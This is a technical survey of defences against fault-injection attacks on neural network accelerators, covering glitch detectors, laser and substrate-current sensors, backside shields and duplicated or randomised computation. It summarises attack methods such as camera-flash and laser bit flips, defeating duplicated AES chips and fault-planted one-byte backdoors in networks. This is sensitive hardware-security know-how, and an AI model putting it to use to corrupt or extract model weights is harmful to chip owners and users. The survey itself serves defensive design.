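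The detectors still take up little area. On an assumed die of 800 square millimetres, one detector of 0.0048 square millimetres takes up about 0.0006%, and a thousand take up 4.8 square millimetres, or 0.6%. If the thousand were spread evenly, each would cover a square about 0.9 millimetres wide, and no point on the die would be more than about 0.65 millimetres from a detector. The electromagnetic probe that Maji and colleagues used is 4 millimetres across, so around 16 detectors would lie beneath it, and fewer would lie beneath a finer probe.

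This calculation leaves out wiring, calibration and testing. Alarm signals have to cross the die quickly, and a thousand sensors calibrated like Intel's would need a thousand delay settings for each combination of voltage and frequency. The calculation also uses the area of a detector designed for a 40-megahertz clock. A better match is a 28-nanometre version of the delay-locked monitor, which He and colleagues laid out and simulated but did not fabricate. It handles clocks of up to 2 gigahertz and occupies 0.00046 square millimetres. A thousand pairs would take up about 0.9 square millimetres, or 0.11% of the die.

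Area percentages from cipher chips don't apply to accelerators in the same way. The 1.1% in *SNIFF* is relative to a small cipher circuit. On an 800-square-millimetre die, 1.1% would be 8.8 square millimetres, enough for more than 1,800 of the 5-nanometre detectors. The number a chip needs depends on how far from a pulse a sensor still responds, and only measurements on that chip can determine that distance.

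### Sensors and droop monitors in existing chips

Intel says its replica circuit protects against glitches on the clock and voltage pins and against electromagnetic injection. The circuit monitors the supply and clock of the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small processor that acts as the platform's root of trust. An alarm resets only that engine. With few changes, the design could protect an accelerator's root of trust, but it would not detect an electromagnetic pulse over a distant multiply-accumulate array. Microchip builds clock-glitch detection into its PolarFire FPGAs, which customers can program as accelerators.

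Intel's engineers used the replica circuit to track how chips slow down with age before they used it for security. They chose it over new analogue sensors partly because it was already proven. He and colleagues trace the circuit to earlier work on droop tolerance and on a 22-nanometre graphics core, where the aim was to reduce the safety margin in the supply voltage. The basic sensor has therefore already worked in a graphics processor, and an accelerator that has such monitors to save energy could also use them to detect attacks, with little extra chip area.

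A droop monitor helps the chip keep working through a voltage dip, and for efficiency the chip can ignore any dip it survives. A security monitor should record those dips too, since repeated small ones may come from an attacker searching for the right setting. Razor, which He and colleagues also examined, places tiny detectors in critical registers to catch data arriving just after the clock tick. In a multiply-accumulate array, this would detect an actual late result and not just a suspicious voltage. But Razor misses skipped clock cycles and some other clock glitches, and detecting deliberate glitches requires a longer checking period. Fast signals from the next cycle could then arrive during that period and be mistaken for late ones, so designers would have to add many delay gates to slow them down.

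Droop circuits can also prevent a fault instead of reporting it. In *Mitigating Power Supply Glitch based Fault Attacks*, Singh, Kar and colleagues adjusted the clock edges when the supply of a 130-nanometre chip dipped, to give the slowed signals time to arrive. The chip's AES cipher engine kept working correctly through supply glitches. For an accelerator whose owner needs correct answers, this is better than raising an alarm and discarding the result. The method works only if the clock can respond quickly enough and stretch far enough to compensate for the glitch, so the chip still needs an alarm for larger disturbances.

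### Detectors that use machine learning

Ordinary droops follow patterns, so a trained model might distinguish them from attacks better than a fixed threshold. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on a 16-megahertz microcontroller. They injected voltage glitches, recorded the clock with an oscilloscope and trained a small neural network to sort the recordings into normal operation, glitches that left the device running and glitches that reset it. The network classified 99.2% of the recordings correctly and never labelled a normal one as a glitch.

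The test was easier than a real deployment. To balance the classes, the team removed many glitches of other strengths, including some close to the boundary between those the device survives and those that reset it. Only about 450 of the original recordings showed normal operation, and each lasted 8 microseconds, for a total of less than 4 milliseconds. The detector also ran on stored recordings, not in real time. A version for an accelerator would need training data from many networks, batch sizes and operating points, because a customer's new model could produce droops absent from the training data. Gambra and colleagues also describe earlier work in which machine learning adjusted each sensor's threshold separately and improved the detection of electromagnetic attacks. That seems a more practical use on a large die, since the thresholds can be set before the chip ships.

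In *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors*, Köylü (2023) built two kinds of sensor. One uses ring oscillators and responds to changes in both the clock and the supply voltage. The other monitors how often the network's neurons are active and flags unusual rates. The activation sensor doesn't need to be near the pulse and can respond to damage that remains after the voltage has recovered, such as a corrupted weight. It would probably have trouble detecting the single-byte backdoors of Hommes and colleagues, since the activation rates of other neurons may stay close to normal.

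## Light sensors, substrate-current sensors and shields against lasers

A laser can change a single bit while the supply voltage and clock stay normal across the rest of the chip, so a glitch detector may miss it. Light became a serious threat to smart cards in 2002, when Skorobogatov and Anderson described in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* how to change individual memory bits with a second-hand camera flash that cost £20. They removed the package of a common microcontroller with 68 bytes of memory, taped the flash to a microscope at 1,500x magnification, and narrowed the light with a hole in aluminium foil. They then filled the memory with a known value, fired the flash and read the memory back.

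Researchers could use light to set or clear any memory bit they chose. Light on one part of a memory cell turned a 1 into a 0, and light on another part did the reverse. By flashing one cell after another, they also worked out where each address lay on the chip, so an attacker doesn't need the manufacturer's drawings.

### How light changes a bit

Each electron that light frees in the silicon leaves behind a hole, which acts like a positive charge. The two usually recombine at once, with no effect. But *Security characterisation of a hardened AES cryptosystem using a laser* (Roscian, Praden and colleagues, 2012) explains that at some junctions inside a transistor, a strong electric field pulls them apart first. This produces a burst of current within picoseconds, followed by a slower trickle.

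The electric field is strongest in transistors that are switched off. An inverter has two transistors, and the input determines which one is off, so the vulnerable spot depends on the data. A memory cell is two inverters in a loop. If the laser-induced current flips one inverter's output, the other follows and the loop holds the wrong value. In ordinary logic, the pulse has no lasting effect unless it reaches a register just as the clock ticks.

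Lasers do this much more precisely than a camera flash. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) attacked a 3 by 2.5 millimetre microcontroller through the back of the chip. By moving a 15-micrometre spot across its flash memory, they could change each bit of a 32-bit word in turn from 0 to 1 as the processor read it. Two beams changed two bits at once. The stored copy stayed correct, so a later check of the memory would not detect the fault. Microcontrollers often keep a network's weights in flash memory. Dumont and colleagues cite a simulated attack that cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits.

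### Photodetectors

The simplest defence is to detect the light. In *Optical fault injection attacks in smart card chips*, a thesis co-supervised by engineers at the card-chip maker NXP, Anagnostopoulos (2014) calls light detectors the most common countermeasure. The detector can be a photodiode, which produces a current when light hits its junction, or a phototransistor, which also amplifies that current but responds more slowly. A separate circuit raises an alarm when the current passes a threshold, and several detectors can share one circuit to save area.

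Scattered detectors work well against a camera flash, a wide beam or room light on a running chip without its package, but less well against a focused laser. If detectors are 100 micrometres apart, a 2-micrometre spot can easily fall between them. Closing the gaps takes many more detectors, which Anagnostopoulos notes can be large.

The attacker can also choose a wavelength that the detectors barely register. Silicon photodiodes respond to light up to about 1,100 nanometres, but researchers have caused faults at 1,280 and 1,340 nanometres. A single photon at those wavelengths has too little energy to free an electron, but silicon can absorb two photons together at the focus of an intense beam. Two 1,340-nanometre photons carry as much energy as one 670-nanometre photon. The silicon is transparent away from the focus, so a detector next to the target may produce almost no signal.

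### Sensors for substrate current

A more thorough defence, which comes from work on cosmic rays, measures the current that the laser causes. This current spreads through the substrate, the silicon beneath the transistors, so a sensor can detect a hit some distance away. Very little current normally flows through the contacts that connect the substrate to the supply, but a laser pulse drives roughly a milliampere through them.

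Matsuda, Fujii and colleagues (2018), in *A 286 F2/Cell Distributed Bulk-Current Sensor and Secure Flush Code Eraser*, built this defence into an AES cipher core on a 180-nanometre test chip ("bulk" is another name for the substrate). It works as follows:

1. They replaced the core's usual substrate contacts with 336 small sensors. Each has four transistors and takes up about as much room as 2.6 simple logic gates.
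2. A laser pulse sends current through the nearest sensors, and each sensor amplifies the resulting voltage change.
3. Groups of 15 sensors share an output wire. A signal on the wire flips a latch, which raises the alarm.
4. The alarm disconnects the core from its supply and drains the remaining charge, which erases the faulty data within nanoseconds.

The sensors are 60 micrometres apart in one direction but 6 in the other, because the transistors sit in narrow, electrically separate strips of silicon and each strip needs its own sensors. In simulation, a sensor responded to a current pulse of 200 microamperes, while flipping a register took about 500.

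Matsuda and colleagues then fired a laser with a 2-micrometre spot through the back of the chip. A register began to flip at 4.2 nanojoules, and the sensors detected much lower energies, even when the beam landed midway between them. The design aimed for full coverage, but the opening in the test board exposed only 258 of the 336 sensors, and spilled glue made the sensors at the edge of the opening slightly less sensitive. The results therefore support full coverage only for the exposed area, on one chip and with one type of laser.

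The whole defence increased the core's area by 28%, with the sensor array adding 19.6 percentage points and the alarm latches and erasing circuit adding the rest. Power rose by 0.05 milliwatts, or 0.3% of a simulated total of 15 milliwatts, because the sensors draw almost no power when idle. The maximum clock speed fell by 6.8% because the switches that disconnect the core also lower its supply voltage slightly. An accelerator that used the sensors without these switches would avoid most of that slowdown.

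An attacker might also attack the sensors first. *Power-Off Laser Attack Against Bulk Built-in Current Sensors* (Viera, Backert and Dutertre) investigates whether a laser can disable a sensor or permanently shift its threshold while the chip has no power and cannot raise an alarm. A designer could respond by testing the sensors each time the chip starts.

### Shields on the front and back

Many security chips have a shield, a dense layer of metal above the circuits. In an active shield, the wires in this layer carry changing signals, so the chip can detect if someone cuts them. The shield protects the front of the chip against light and probing needles. Skorobogatov and Anderson warned that this wasn't enough, because an infrared laser can pass through the silicon from the back.

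Miki, Nagata and colleagues (2020), in *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, also put a shield on the back of a cipher chip. They thinned the chip to 40 micrometres, etched a winding groove into its back and filled the groove with copper. A tiny current constantly runs through this wire. If an attacker cuts or grinds away the copper, the current stops and a latch raises the alarm. An attacker might try to bridge the wire before cutting it, so the design can include dummy wires at a higher voltage between the loops, which also set off the alarm if the bridge touches them.

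The detection circuit takes up 0.0025% of the chip, though that figure leaves out the cost of the extra manufacturing steps. The gaps between the copper lines are a bigger weakness. The lines are 15 micrometres wide and 10 micrometres apart, so they cover about 60% of the back, and a focused beam fits easily between them. Miki and colleagues suggest placing the most important registers directly under the copper, which is feasible for a cipher's key registers but not for a whole multiply-accumulate array. In *Physical Attack Protection Techniques for IC Chip Level Hardware Security*, Nagata, Miki and Miura (2022) report that a voltage monitor on the front could still detect a laser aimed through a gap, so a shield and substrate sensors work better together than either does alone.

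On a large accelerator, the shield would need a different layout. With the same spacing, a single wire over an 800-square-millimetre die would be about 32 metres long, and one manufacturing defect would break it. Designers would probably divide the wire into many shorter ones, each with its own detector.

### Why the cost grows with the die

A laser's effect is local, so sensors must be placed near every spot that needs protection. A single glitch detector can monitor a whole supply domain because a voltage dip reaches everything in it. At the spacing Matsuda and colleagues used, each laser sensor covers 360 square micrometres, so an 800-square-millimetre die would need about 2.2 million of them. About a thousand glitch detectors would cover the same die.

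If the 28% overhead carried over unchanged, the defence would take up 224 square millimetres, including 157 for the sensor array. The largest chips can't grow by that much, because current lithography machines expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time. The designer would have to remove multiply-accumulate units or memory to make room.

The percentage on a modern chip could be lower or higher. Sensors shrink along with the transistors, while the distance the current spreads depends mainly on the resistance of the silicon, so each sensor could cover more transistors. But the separate strips get narrower in newer processes, which increases the number of rows. Smaller transistors are also easier to flip, so the sensors would have to react to weaker pulses. Matsuda and colleagues expect a process option that isolates the transistors differently to greatly reduce the number of sensors. A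 designer would have to measure these effects on the actual process before relying on any percentage.

Energy use is a much smaller obstacle. Even if the 0.3% figure applied to a 700-watt accelerator, the sensors would use about 2 watts.

Protecting only the most valuable parts avoids most of the added area. The table applies the 28% figure to assumed areas on an 800-square-millimetre die. Each row includes the parts in the rows above it.

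| Protected parts | Assumed area | Added area | Share of the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | 4 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 0.14% |
| Also control sequencer and output stage | 10 mm² | 2.8 mm² | 0.35% |
| Also selected weight buffers | 50 mm² | 14 mm² | 1.75% |
| Whole die | 800 mm² | 224 mm² | 28% |

The root of trust comes first because it holds keys, and attackers have already used lasers on chips that do the same. *Defeating a secure element with multiple laser fault injections* (Heriveaux, 2021) describes how a laser attack could extract secret data from Microchip's ATECC508A, a commercial secure memory. The control sequencer and output stage are small, and one wrong bit there can affect an entire layer or the final answer. Among the buffers, those that hold the first layers' weights are good candidates because damage to early layers tends to be the most harmful. But Matsuda and colleagues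 tested their sensors only in a cipher core built from ordinary logic and registers, and sensors may be harder to fit in large memory blocks, where the cells are packed much more tightly.

Partial coverage leaves most of the multiply-accumulate array exposed. Many single faults there would do no harm, but the backdoor of Hommes and colleagues needs only one wrong byte in an intermediate result. The array therefore needs another check, such as one on its arithmetic.

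A large die also takes the attacker longer to search. To find the right registers, Roscian and colleagues divided the sensitive part of a small AES chip into 36 squares, each 150 micrometres wide, and ran 50 encryptions on each. The same search over 800 square millimetres would take about 1.8 million runs. This gives limited protection because the array consists of thousands of near-identical units, so attackers who understand one unit can predict the sensitive spots in the others.

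### Packaging in devices and servers

Large processors are usually mounted face down (flip-chip), with the circuits and their metal layers facing the circuit board and the back of the silicon facing up. This makes cooling easier, but it also helps an attacker because, as Miki and colleagues point out, only silicon then lies between the back surface and the transistors. A metal shield on the front would protect only the side that is already hard to reach.

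In a camera or other small device, only plastic or a thin heat spreader may cover the back of the chip, and an attacker who owns the device can remove it. Many phones are somewhat harder to attack because a memory package sits on top of the processor, and the attacker has to remove the memory and reconnect it elsewhere before the processor will run normally. The processors in phones and small devices are much smaller than those in data centres, so sensors over all the important logic would take up less area in absolute terms.

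An attacker must remove the large heat sink pressed against the back of a server accelerator before aiming a laser there. The chip draws hundreds of watts and soon overheats without the heat sink, so the attacker must also slow it down or cool it in a way that leaves room for the beam. This would be difficult in a data centre but much less so in a laboratory with a stolen module. Stacked memory helps only if it covers the processor, and on Nvidia's H100 the memory stacks sit beside the processor die and leave its back uncovered. Nagata and colleagues propose stacking a second chip on the back of the chip that holds the cipher, but in an accelerator this would also obstruct cooling.

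### Laser detection for neural network hardware

No published electronic neural network accelerator appears to include light or substrate-current sensors. Maji and colleagues, who built an accelerator with fault detection, list the 28% and 0.3% figures in a comparison with other protected chips, but they excluded lasers from their own threat model because the attacker would have to open the package. Hommes and colleagues list laser attacks on neural networks, all of them on microcontrollers. Dumont and colleagues cite one study that placed each layer of a network in a separate area of an FPGA and tested it under a laser.

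Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, simulated laser attacks on analogue accelerators that store each weight as the resistance of a component called a memristor. In their simulation, an attacker could infer the weights with up to 99.7% accuracy from the extra current that the laser caused.

The published work on detection concerns optical accelerators, which compute with light. A mesh of small devices splits and recombines light beams, and adjustable phase shifters set the weights. Heating one spot with a laser shifts the phase of the light there and so changes the weights. *SecONN* (Nishida, Midoh et al., 2024) simulated this attack on a network that read handwritten digits with 97.8% accuracy. A fault in a random phase shifter lowered accuracy to 93.8% on average, and a fault in the worst one lowered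 it to 2.5%. A temperature sensor could easily miss such local heating.

Their defence checks the outputs. They train the network so that the first and second halves of its output values have nearly equal sums, and a large difference triggers an alarm. A fault that raises both sums equally would go undetected, so they also send light of other wavelengths through the same mesh. The phase shifters affect each wavelength slightly differently, so the sums are less likely to stay balanced for all of them. The check caught 88.7% of the attacks that caused a wrong answer, and it needed no extra optical parts.

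The group extended this work to laser attacks in *PrometheusFree* (Nishida, Midoh and colleagues, 2026). According to Hommes and colleagues, it reduced the attacker's success rate by 92.3% to 95.3% on average. Nishida and Shiomi (2026) report a detection rate of about 96% in *光ニューラルネットワークにおける物理攻撃耐性のシミュレーション*, a summary of simulations on optical networks. These figures are weak evidence of how well substrate-current sensors would work on an electronic accelerator, because the optical defence detects a wrong result rather than the laser itself. An accelerator designer could borrow the balanced sums more easily than the extra wavelengths, which have no direct equivalent in digital logic.

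## Duplicated and repeated computation

Unlike a sensor, duplicated or repeated computation detects a disturbance by its effect on the results. It works whether a laser or a voltage dip caused the error, as long as the copies give different answers. But the check takes about as much computation as the work it protects, which is much harder to accept on an accelerator than on a card.

### Two copies or three

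Spatial redundancy runs the computation on two circuits side by side, which takes about twice the area and little extra time. Temporal redundancy runs it twice on one circuit, which takes twice the time and little extra area. Temporal redundancy can miss permanent damage, because the damaged circuit produces the same error on every run.

Two copies of a computation can reveal an error, but not which result is right. With three copies, the chip can take a majority vote, so if they produce 17, 17 and 25, it outputs 17 and continues. Müller-Gritschneder (2025) states in *Low Overhead Fault Tolerance for tinyML and Security Applications* that two copies usually require more than twice the resources of one, and three copies more than three times.

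Majority voting among three copies suits random errors, because two copies are very unlikely to fail in the same way by chance. But if an attacker corrupts two copies identically, the chip outputs the corrupted result. A chip that requires all three copies to agree would stop instead. In *SNIFF*, Breier and colleagues state that *N* copies cover up to *N* − 1 faults, which is true if the chip requires all copies to agree but not if it takes a vote.

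Designers also have to decide how often to compare results. Barenghi, Breveglieri and colleagues examined this on an ARM processor in *Countermeasures Against Fault Attacks on Software Implemented AES*. Running the whole cipher twice doubles the time, and the gap between runs lets an attacker recharge the equipment and hit the same instruction again. They therefore repeated each instruction immediately, so that a second fault would have to follow within a few clock cycles. With fast on-chip memory, the cipher then took 3.39 times as long as the unprotected version. With slow external memory it took 2.07 times as long, because most of the time was spent waiting for data and the extra comparisons added little. Tripling each instruction raised these figures to 10.63 and 3.38. When they doubled only the instructions in the last three rounds, which most known attacks target, the cipher took 1.83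 times as long with fast memory.

### A cipher chip with two copies

*Design and characterisation of an AES chip embedding countermeasures* (Agoyan, Bouquet and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-documented smart-card example, a 130-nanometre AES chip that the team built and attacked. The chip runs the cipher twice in parallel and compares the copies in every round. The second copy works on complemented data, holding a 0 wherever the first holds a 1 and vice versa. The two copies together always contain the same number of ones, so the chip's power consumption reveals less about the key.

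The protected cipher uses 27,000 gates and an unprotected one 16,500. The team gives the area overhead as 67%. It is below 100% probably because some parts, such as the communication interface, don't need a second copy. In an earlier FPGA design, described in *Strengthening Hardware AES Implementations against Fault Attacks*, Joye, Manet and Rigaud (2007) duplicated the cipher but not its control and interface circuits. The number of logic blocks rose by 59%, from 1,005 to 1,600, and the number of memory blocks doubled from 10 to 20. The clock speed stayed the same.

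Joye and his co-authors also swapped some bits between the two copies in each round, so that an error would spread in a way the attacker couldn't easily follow. In their simulations of one attack, two faults gave a 71% chance of finding a key byte in an ordinary AES circuit. With the swapped bits, the attacker needed 16 faults for the same chance. They noted that an attacker might still succeed by causing the same fault in both copies at the right moment, but that experts considered this unrealistic at the time.

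*A Side-Channel and Fault-Attack Resistant AES Circuit Working on Duplicated Complemented Values* (Fournier, Doulcier and colleagues, 2011) reported that a 130-nanometre encryption chip resisted fault attacks. Its error detection worked against a laser with a spot about 50 micrometres wide. *Design of a duplicated fault-detecting AES chip* (Agoyan, Bouquet and colleagues, 2011) then described a practical attack by the same team, which shortened a single clock cycle. Of 60,000 encryptions with a glitch in the ninth of the ten rounds, 235 produced a one-byte error that the chip's comparison missed. Another 20,000 attempts on the eighth round gave six usable outputs. Together, these revealed 13 of the 16 bytes of the last round key and narrowed another byte to three candidates. With the other two bytes unknown, that leaves 3 × 256 × 256, or about 197,000, possible keys, which a computer can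 try almost instantly.

Agoyan and colleagues believed they were the first to show in practice that cheap equipment could defeat duplication on an AES chip. In another 2011 paper, the survey *Review of fault injection mechanisms and consequences on countermeasures design*, Dutertre, Fournier and colleagues also warned that low-cost attacks had exposed flaws in hardware duplication, which designers usually considered secure.

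### Identical faults

The comparison failed because the faults corrupted both copies in the same way. A clock glitch reaches both copies, unlike a small laser spot. Since the copies have the same structure, their slowest paths are in the same places and the same bits tend to arrive late. The designers of the AES chip had even matched the gate types in both copies by hand to balance their power consumption. This matching probably made identical timing faults more likely.

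Complemented data can expose some identical faults but can miss those caused by late signals. Suppose a bit is 0 in the first copy and 1 in the second, and a pulse forces both to 1. The two bits should be opposites but are now equal, so the chip raises an alarm. But if the first bit should change from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0, a shortened clock cycle can leave both at their old values. They are still opposites, so the comparison does not detect the fault.

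Running the second copy a little later is a better defence against a single shortened cycle, because the glitch then hits the two copies at different steps, but it helps less against longer disturbances. At 1 gigahertz, a 4-nanosecond voltage dip lasts four clock cycles. If the second copy runs one cycle behind, both copies execute three of the same steps during the dip. A longer delay would prevent this overlap, but the chip must store the first copy's results until the second catches up. An array that produces 1,000 bytes per cycle would need a 100-kilobyte buffer for a delay of 100 cycles.

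Breier and colleagues suggest randomising when each copy runs, which makes it hard to repeat a fault at the same step. An accelerator could compute the blocks of a layer in one order and repeat them in another. An attacker who injects a fault at the same moment in both runs would then usually hit different blocks. This works only if the attacker can't observe or predict the order. Power consumption might reveal part of the order, particularly if the blocks differ in size.

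Copies can also differ in design. A second circuit with different slow paths would be less likely to fail in the same way as the first during a voltage dip. On an accelerator, it would take less extra hardware to assign each repeated sum to a different multiply-accumulate unit. That would help against a laser aimed at one unit, but a chip-wide glitch may affect all the units alike because they share one design.

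### The cost on an accelerator

To duplicate computation, a designer can split the existing array in two or add a second one. Splitting the 65,536 multiply-accumulate units of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit would leave 32,768 for useful work and halve the peak throughput. Adding a second array keeps the throughput but may not be possible on the largest chips. If the array fills a quarter of an 800-square-millimetre die, a copy increases the die to 1,000 square millimetres, well above the lithography limit of 858. Splitting reduces throughput less when the array spends much of its time waiting for memory.

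Repeating the work can also double the memory traffic. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 megabytes of 8-bit weights. If the buffers can't hold them all and the chip finishes the layer before repeating it, it has to fetch the weights twice, a total of 33.6 megabytes. It can avoid the second fetch by repeating each block while its weights are still in the buffer, or by sending each weight to both halves of a split array.

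Sharing the weights creates a different weakness, because a weight that is wrong when it reaches the array produces the same wrong result in both copies of the computation. Barenghi and colleagues describe this problem on processors with a cache, a small memory that keeps recently used data. If a fault corrupts a value as the processor loads it, the cache may keep the bad value and return it for the second load. Clearing the value from the cache before the second load increased the running time with every instruction doubled only from 2.07 to 2.10 times the unprotected time, since their program already loaded everything twice. The added overhead is much larger for an accelerator that has to refetch all its weights.

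Even a fresh copy doesn't help if the fault is in the external memory. Repeating the computation would probably not have exposed the collapses on the Intel stick either, because they lasted until Kučerák and colleagues reloaded the model. Duplicated arithmetic therefore needs a separate check on the stored weights and instructions.

### An accelerator that can switch duplication off

Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, designed an accelerator for satellites that duplicates its work only when a task requires it. A satellite needs reliable results to avoid a collision, but can accept an occasional error when it discards cloudy photographs. The accelerator has 16 processing elements, each with its own multiply-accumulate units, in two halves of eight. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of the input. In redundancy mode, they work like this:

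1. The chip loads the same inputs into both halves, with the second half running one clock cycle behind.
2. It fetches each weight once and sends it to both halves.
3. It delays the first half's outputs by a cycle and compares them with the second half's, bit by bit, before writing anything to memory.
4. If the outputs differ, the chip recomputes that block.

Error-correcting codes protect the data on its way to and from memory, which partly makes up for sharing the weights. The accelerator has three copies of the control logic and takes a vote of their outputs. Tripling the control logic and adding the logic for two modes increased its area by 240%, but it still takes up about a tenth of the accelerator. In a 12-nanometre process, the whole accelerator grew by 15%, from 0.235 to 0.271 square millimetres. These figures come from a complete chip layout and simulations, not from a fabricated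 chip.

| Compared with the original accelerator | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput on a typical image layer | 5% lower | 48% lower |
| Energy efficiency on the same layer | 11% lower | 53% lower |

In redundancy mode, the arithmetic takes exactly twice as long as on the original accelerator, but loading the inputs takes 41% longer and writing the outputs 11% longer. Throughput therefore falls by slightly less than half. A small image classifier took 0.94 milliseconds in performance mode and 1.83 milliseconds in redundancy mode.

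Tedeschi and colleagues tested the protection by simulating 100,000 random faults for each scenario, each of which flipped one stored bit or disturbed one logic signal for a cycle. The original accelerator wrote a wrong result to memory in 6.5% to 7.6% of the runs, depending on the layer type. In redundancy mode, the failure rate fell by about 96%, to between 0.20% and 0.25%. Recomputing the block corrected every error the chip detected. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voting circuits or the error-correction logic, which have no second copy to check them.

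Recomputing one block adds little time if faults are rare. A single fault made a small test layer take 5.86% longer, but a layer with more than ten times as many positions took 0.48% longer, because the repeated block was a smaller part of the larger layer's work. Restarting the entire layer from software would waste everything computed up to that point.

The results are strong evidence of protection against radiation, which the accelerator was designed to withstand, but much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker. Every simulated run contained one fault in one place, so none could corrupt both halves in the way that defeated the AES chip. A voltage glitch reaches both halves. Many electromagnetic pulses would too, because the probe Maji and colleagues used is 4 millimetres across, while the accelerator, if it is roughly square, is about half a millimetre across. The one-cycle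 delay should expose many faults from a single shortened clock cycle, but a voltage dip lasting several cycles could still cause identical faults in both halves. Measuring how often that happens would require glitch and pulse tests on a fabricated chip.

### Exact and tolerant comparison

Safe-NEureka can compare its outputs bit by bit because it works with integers. Adding the same integers in a different order gives the same total, as long as no intermediate sum goes out of range. If a unit caps every sum at 127, then 100 + 50 − 60 gives 67, because the first addition stops at 127, while 100 − 60 + 50 gives 90. Accelerators usually avoid this by adding 8-bit products into much wider running sums.

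Floating-point numbers need more care because the chip may round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two floating-point copies still match exactly if they perform the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, which an accelerator with a fixed schedule can do.

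Two copies of a computation may add the same numbers in a different order if a GPU divides a sum between units as they become free, or if the second copy runs on a chip with a different array size. Deliberately making the copies different can have the same effect. The comparison then has to accept small discrepancies, so faults that change the result by less than the tolerance go undetected.

Most such faults won't change the answer, but they can still reveal weights. In the sign-flipping attack from *SNIFF*, for example, if the input is 0.02 and the weight is 0.1, the product is 0.002, and flipping its sign changes the sum by 0.004. A comparison with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts the faulty sum. An attacker who knows the input and sees the output precisely enough can divide the change by twice the input, 0.04, and recover the weight, 0.1. The attacker could also choose pictures that make the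 relevant input small enough to keep the change within the tolerance. Rounding the scores before releasing them would make this harder.

Some designs compare two computations that are similar but not identical, so they have to tolerate some difference between the results. Tedeschi and colleagues describe one called HAp-FT, which assigns similar sets of weights to neighbouring columns of the array and raises an alarm if their outputs differ by more than a threshold. Its designers estimate that it adds 2.7% to the area. However, the method relies on many floating-point bit flips causing either tiny or enormous changes in value, and Tedeschi and colleagues consider it less effective for integers.

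Exact comparison also allows a kind of repetition that needs much less computation. In *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*, Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021) store one reference picture and the 1,000 scores that the fault-free network gives it. The device regularly runs the picture again and raises an alarm if any score has changed. This causes no false alarms as long as the arithmetic is repeatable. Running the reference picture after every 100 ordinary ones adds about 1% to the computation.

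The method catches only faults that are still present when the check runs, so it could detect a damaged weight but not a brief error in a single answer. It could also miss a damaged weight whose input is zero for the reference picture, since the product is then zero whatever the weight. Using several reference pictures would reduce that risk. The stored picture and scores need protection too, and Köylü and colleagues suggest keeping them in tamper-proof memory.

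### Duplicating the most important parts

Many faults in a neural network do little harm, so a designer may get most of the benefit by duplicating only the sensitive parts. Köylü, Hamdioui and Taouil (2022) developed two ways to choose these parts in *Smart Redundancy Schemes for ANNs against Fault Attacks*. They showed a trained network 1,000 pictures and calculated how further training would adjust each weight after each picture. One scheme gives priority to the weights with the largest total adjustments, the other to those whose adjustments vary most. Neurons, the units that each compute one output of a layer, can then be ranked by adding up the scores of the weights connected to them.

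They then duplicated 30% of the neurons, for an overhead of about 30%, and injected random faults into the weights and biases (constants added to the sums) while the network classified another 1,000 pictures. With one fault per run in the network AlexNet, the variance scheme missed 3 wrong first choices. An older method that duplicates the last hidden layer, at an overhead of 37% to 39%, missed 19. With ten faults per run, the variance scheme missed none and the older method missed 155. The variance scheme did worse on GoogLeNet, missing 20 wrong first choices with one fault per run. Köylü and colleagues report overall protection of 93% to 99%.

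The variance scheme did better with ten faults because one hit on a duplicated neuron is enough to raise the alarm. If each random fault has a 30% chance of hitting one, all ten miss only about 3% of the time. But an attacker with a copy of the model could work out which neurons are likely to have duplicates and aim at the others. The backdoor of Hommes and colleagues would be especially hard to cover, because the attacker could choose a trigger value that normally has little influence.

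Selective duplication in hardware can also add more than 30% to an accelerator's area and energy use. Tedeschi and colleagues compare their design, Safe-NEureka, with Aphelios, an accelerator that duplicates its control logic and uses a smaller second array to recompute only the most important outputs. Aphelios takes up 30.6% more area than an unprotected design, uses 33% more energy and runs 11% slower. Safe-NEureka needs about half as much extra area and can check every output, but it is much slower when it does. Its approach may be better for a chip that checks only some of its tasks, while Aphelios suits one that needs constant partial protection.

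A chip could also do less work by repeating only a randomly chosen 10% of its blocks, which would catch about one in ten isolated faults. That is too few to protect a car from a single wrong answer, but someone stealing weights may need hundreds of faulty outputs. The chance that 100 faults in separate blocks all go undetected is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. This works only if the attacker cannot predict which blocks the chip will repeat and the faults do not corrupt both computations identically.

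### Randomised self-reduction

Both copies can suffer identical faults partly because they process the same numbers. Randomised self-reduction gives each copy different random numbers that lead to the same answer. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) introduced it as a defence against physical attacks. Cryptographers and theoretical computer scientists had long used the idea for other purposes.

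The simplest version works for any linear function *f*, because *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). To compute *f*(*x*), the chip picks a random *r* and calculates *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). The weighted sums in a neural network are linear if the chip adds any bias separately.

Take the weights 2, −1 and 4 and the inputs 5, 3 and 1. The correct sum is 10 − 3 + 4 = 11. Two copies with different random numbers both arrive at 11:

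| | Random numbers *r* | *f*(*x* + *r*) | *f*(*r*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 7, 2, 6 | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| Second copy | 1, 8, 3 | 17 | 6 | 11 |

If an attacker forces the first product to zero in both copies, ordinary duplication computes 0 − 3 + 4 = 1 twice, and the comparison passes. With the random numbers, the fault removes 24 from the 47 in the first copy and 12 from the 17 in the second. The results are −13 and −1, so the chip detects the fault.

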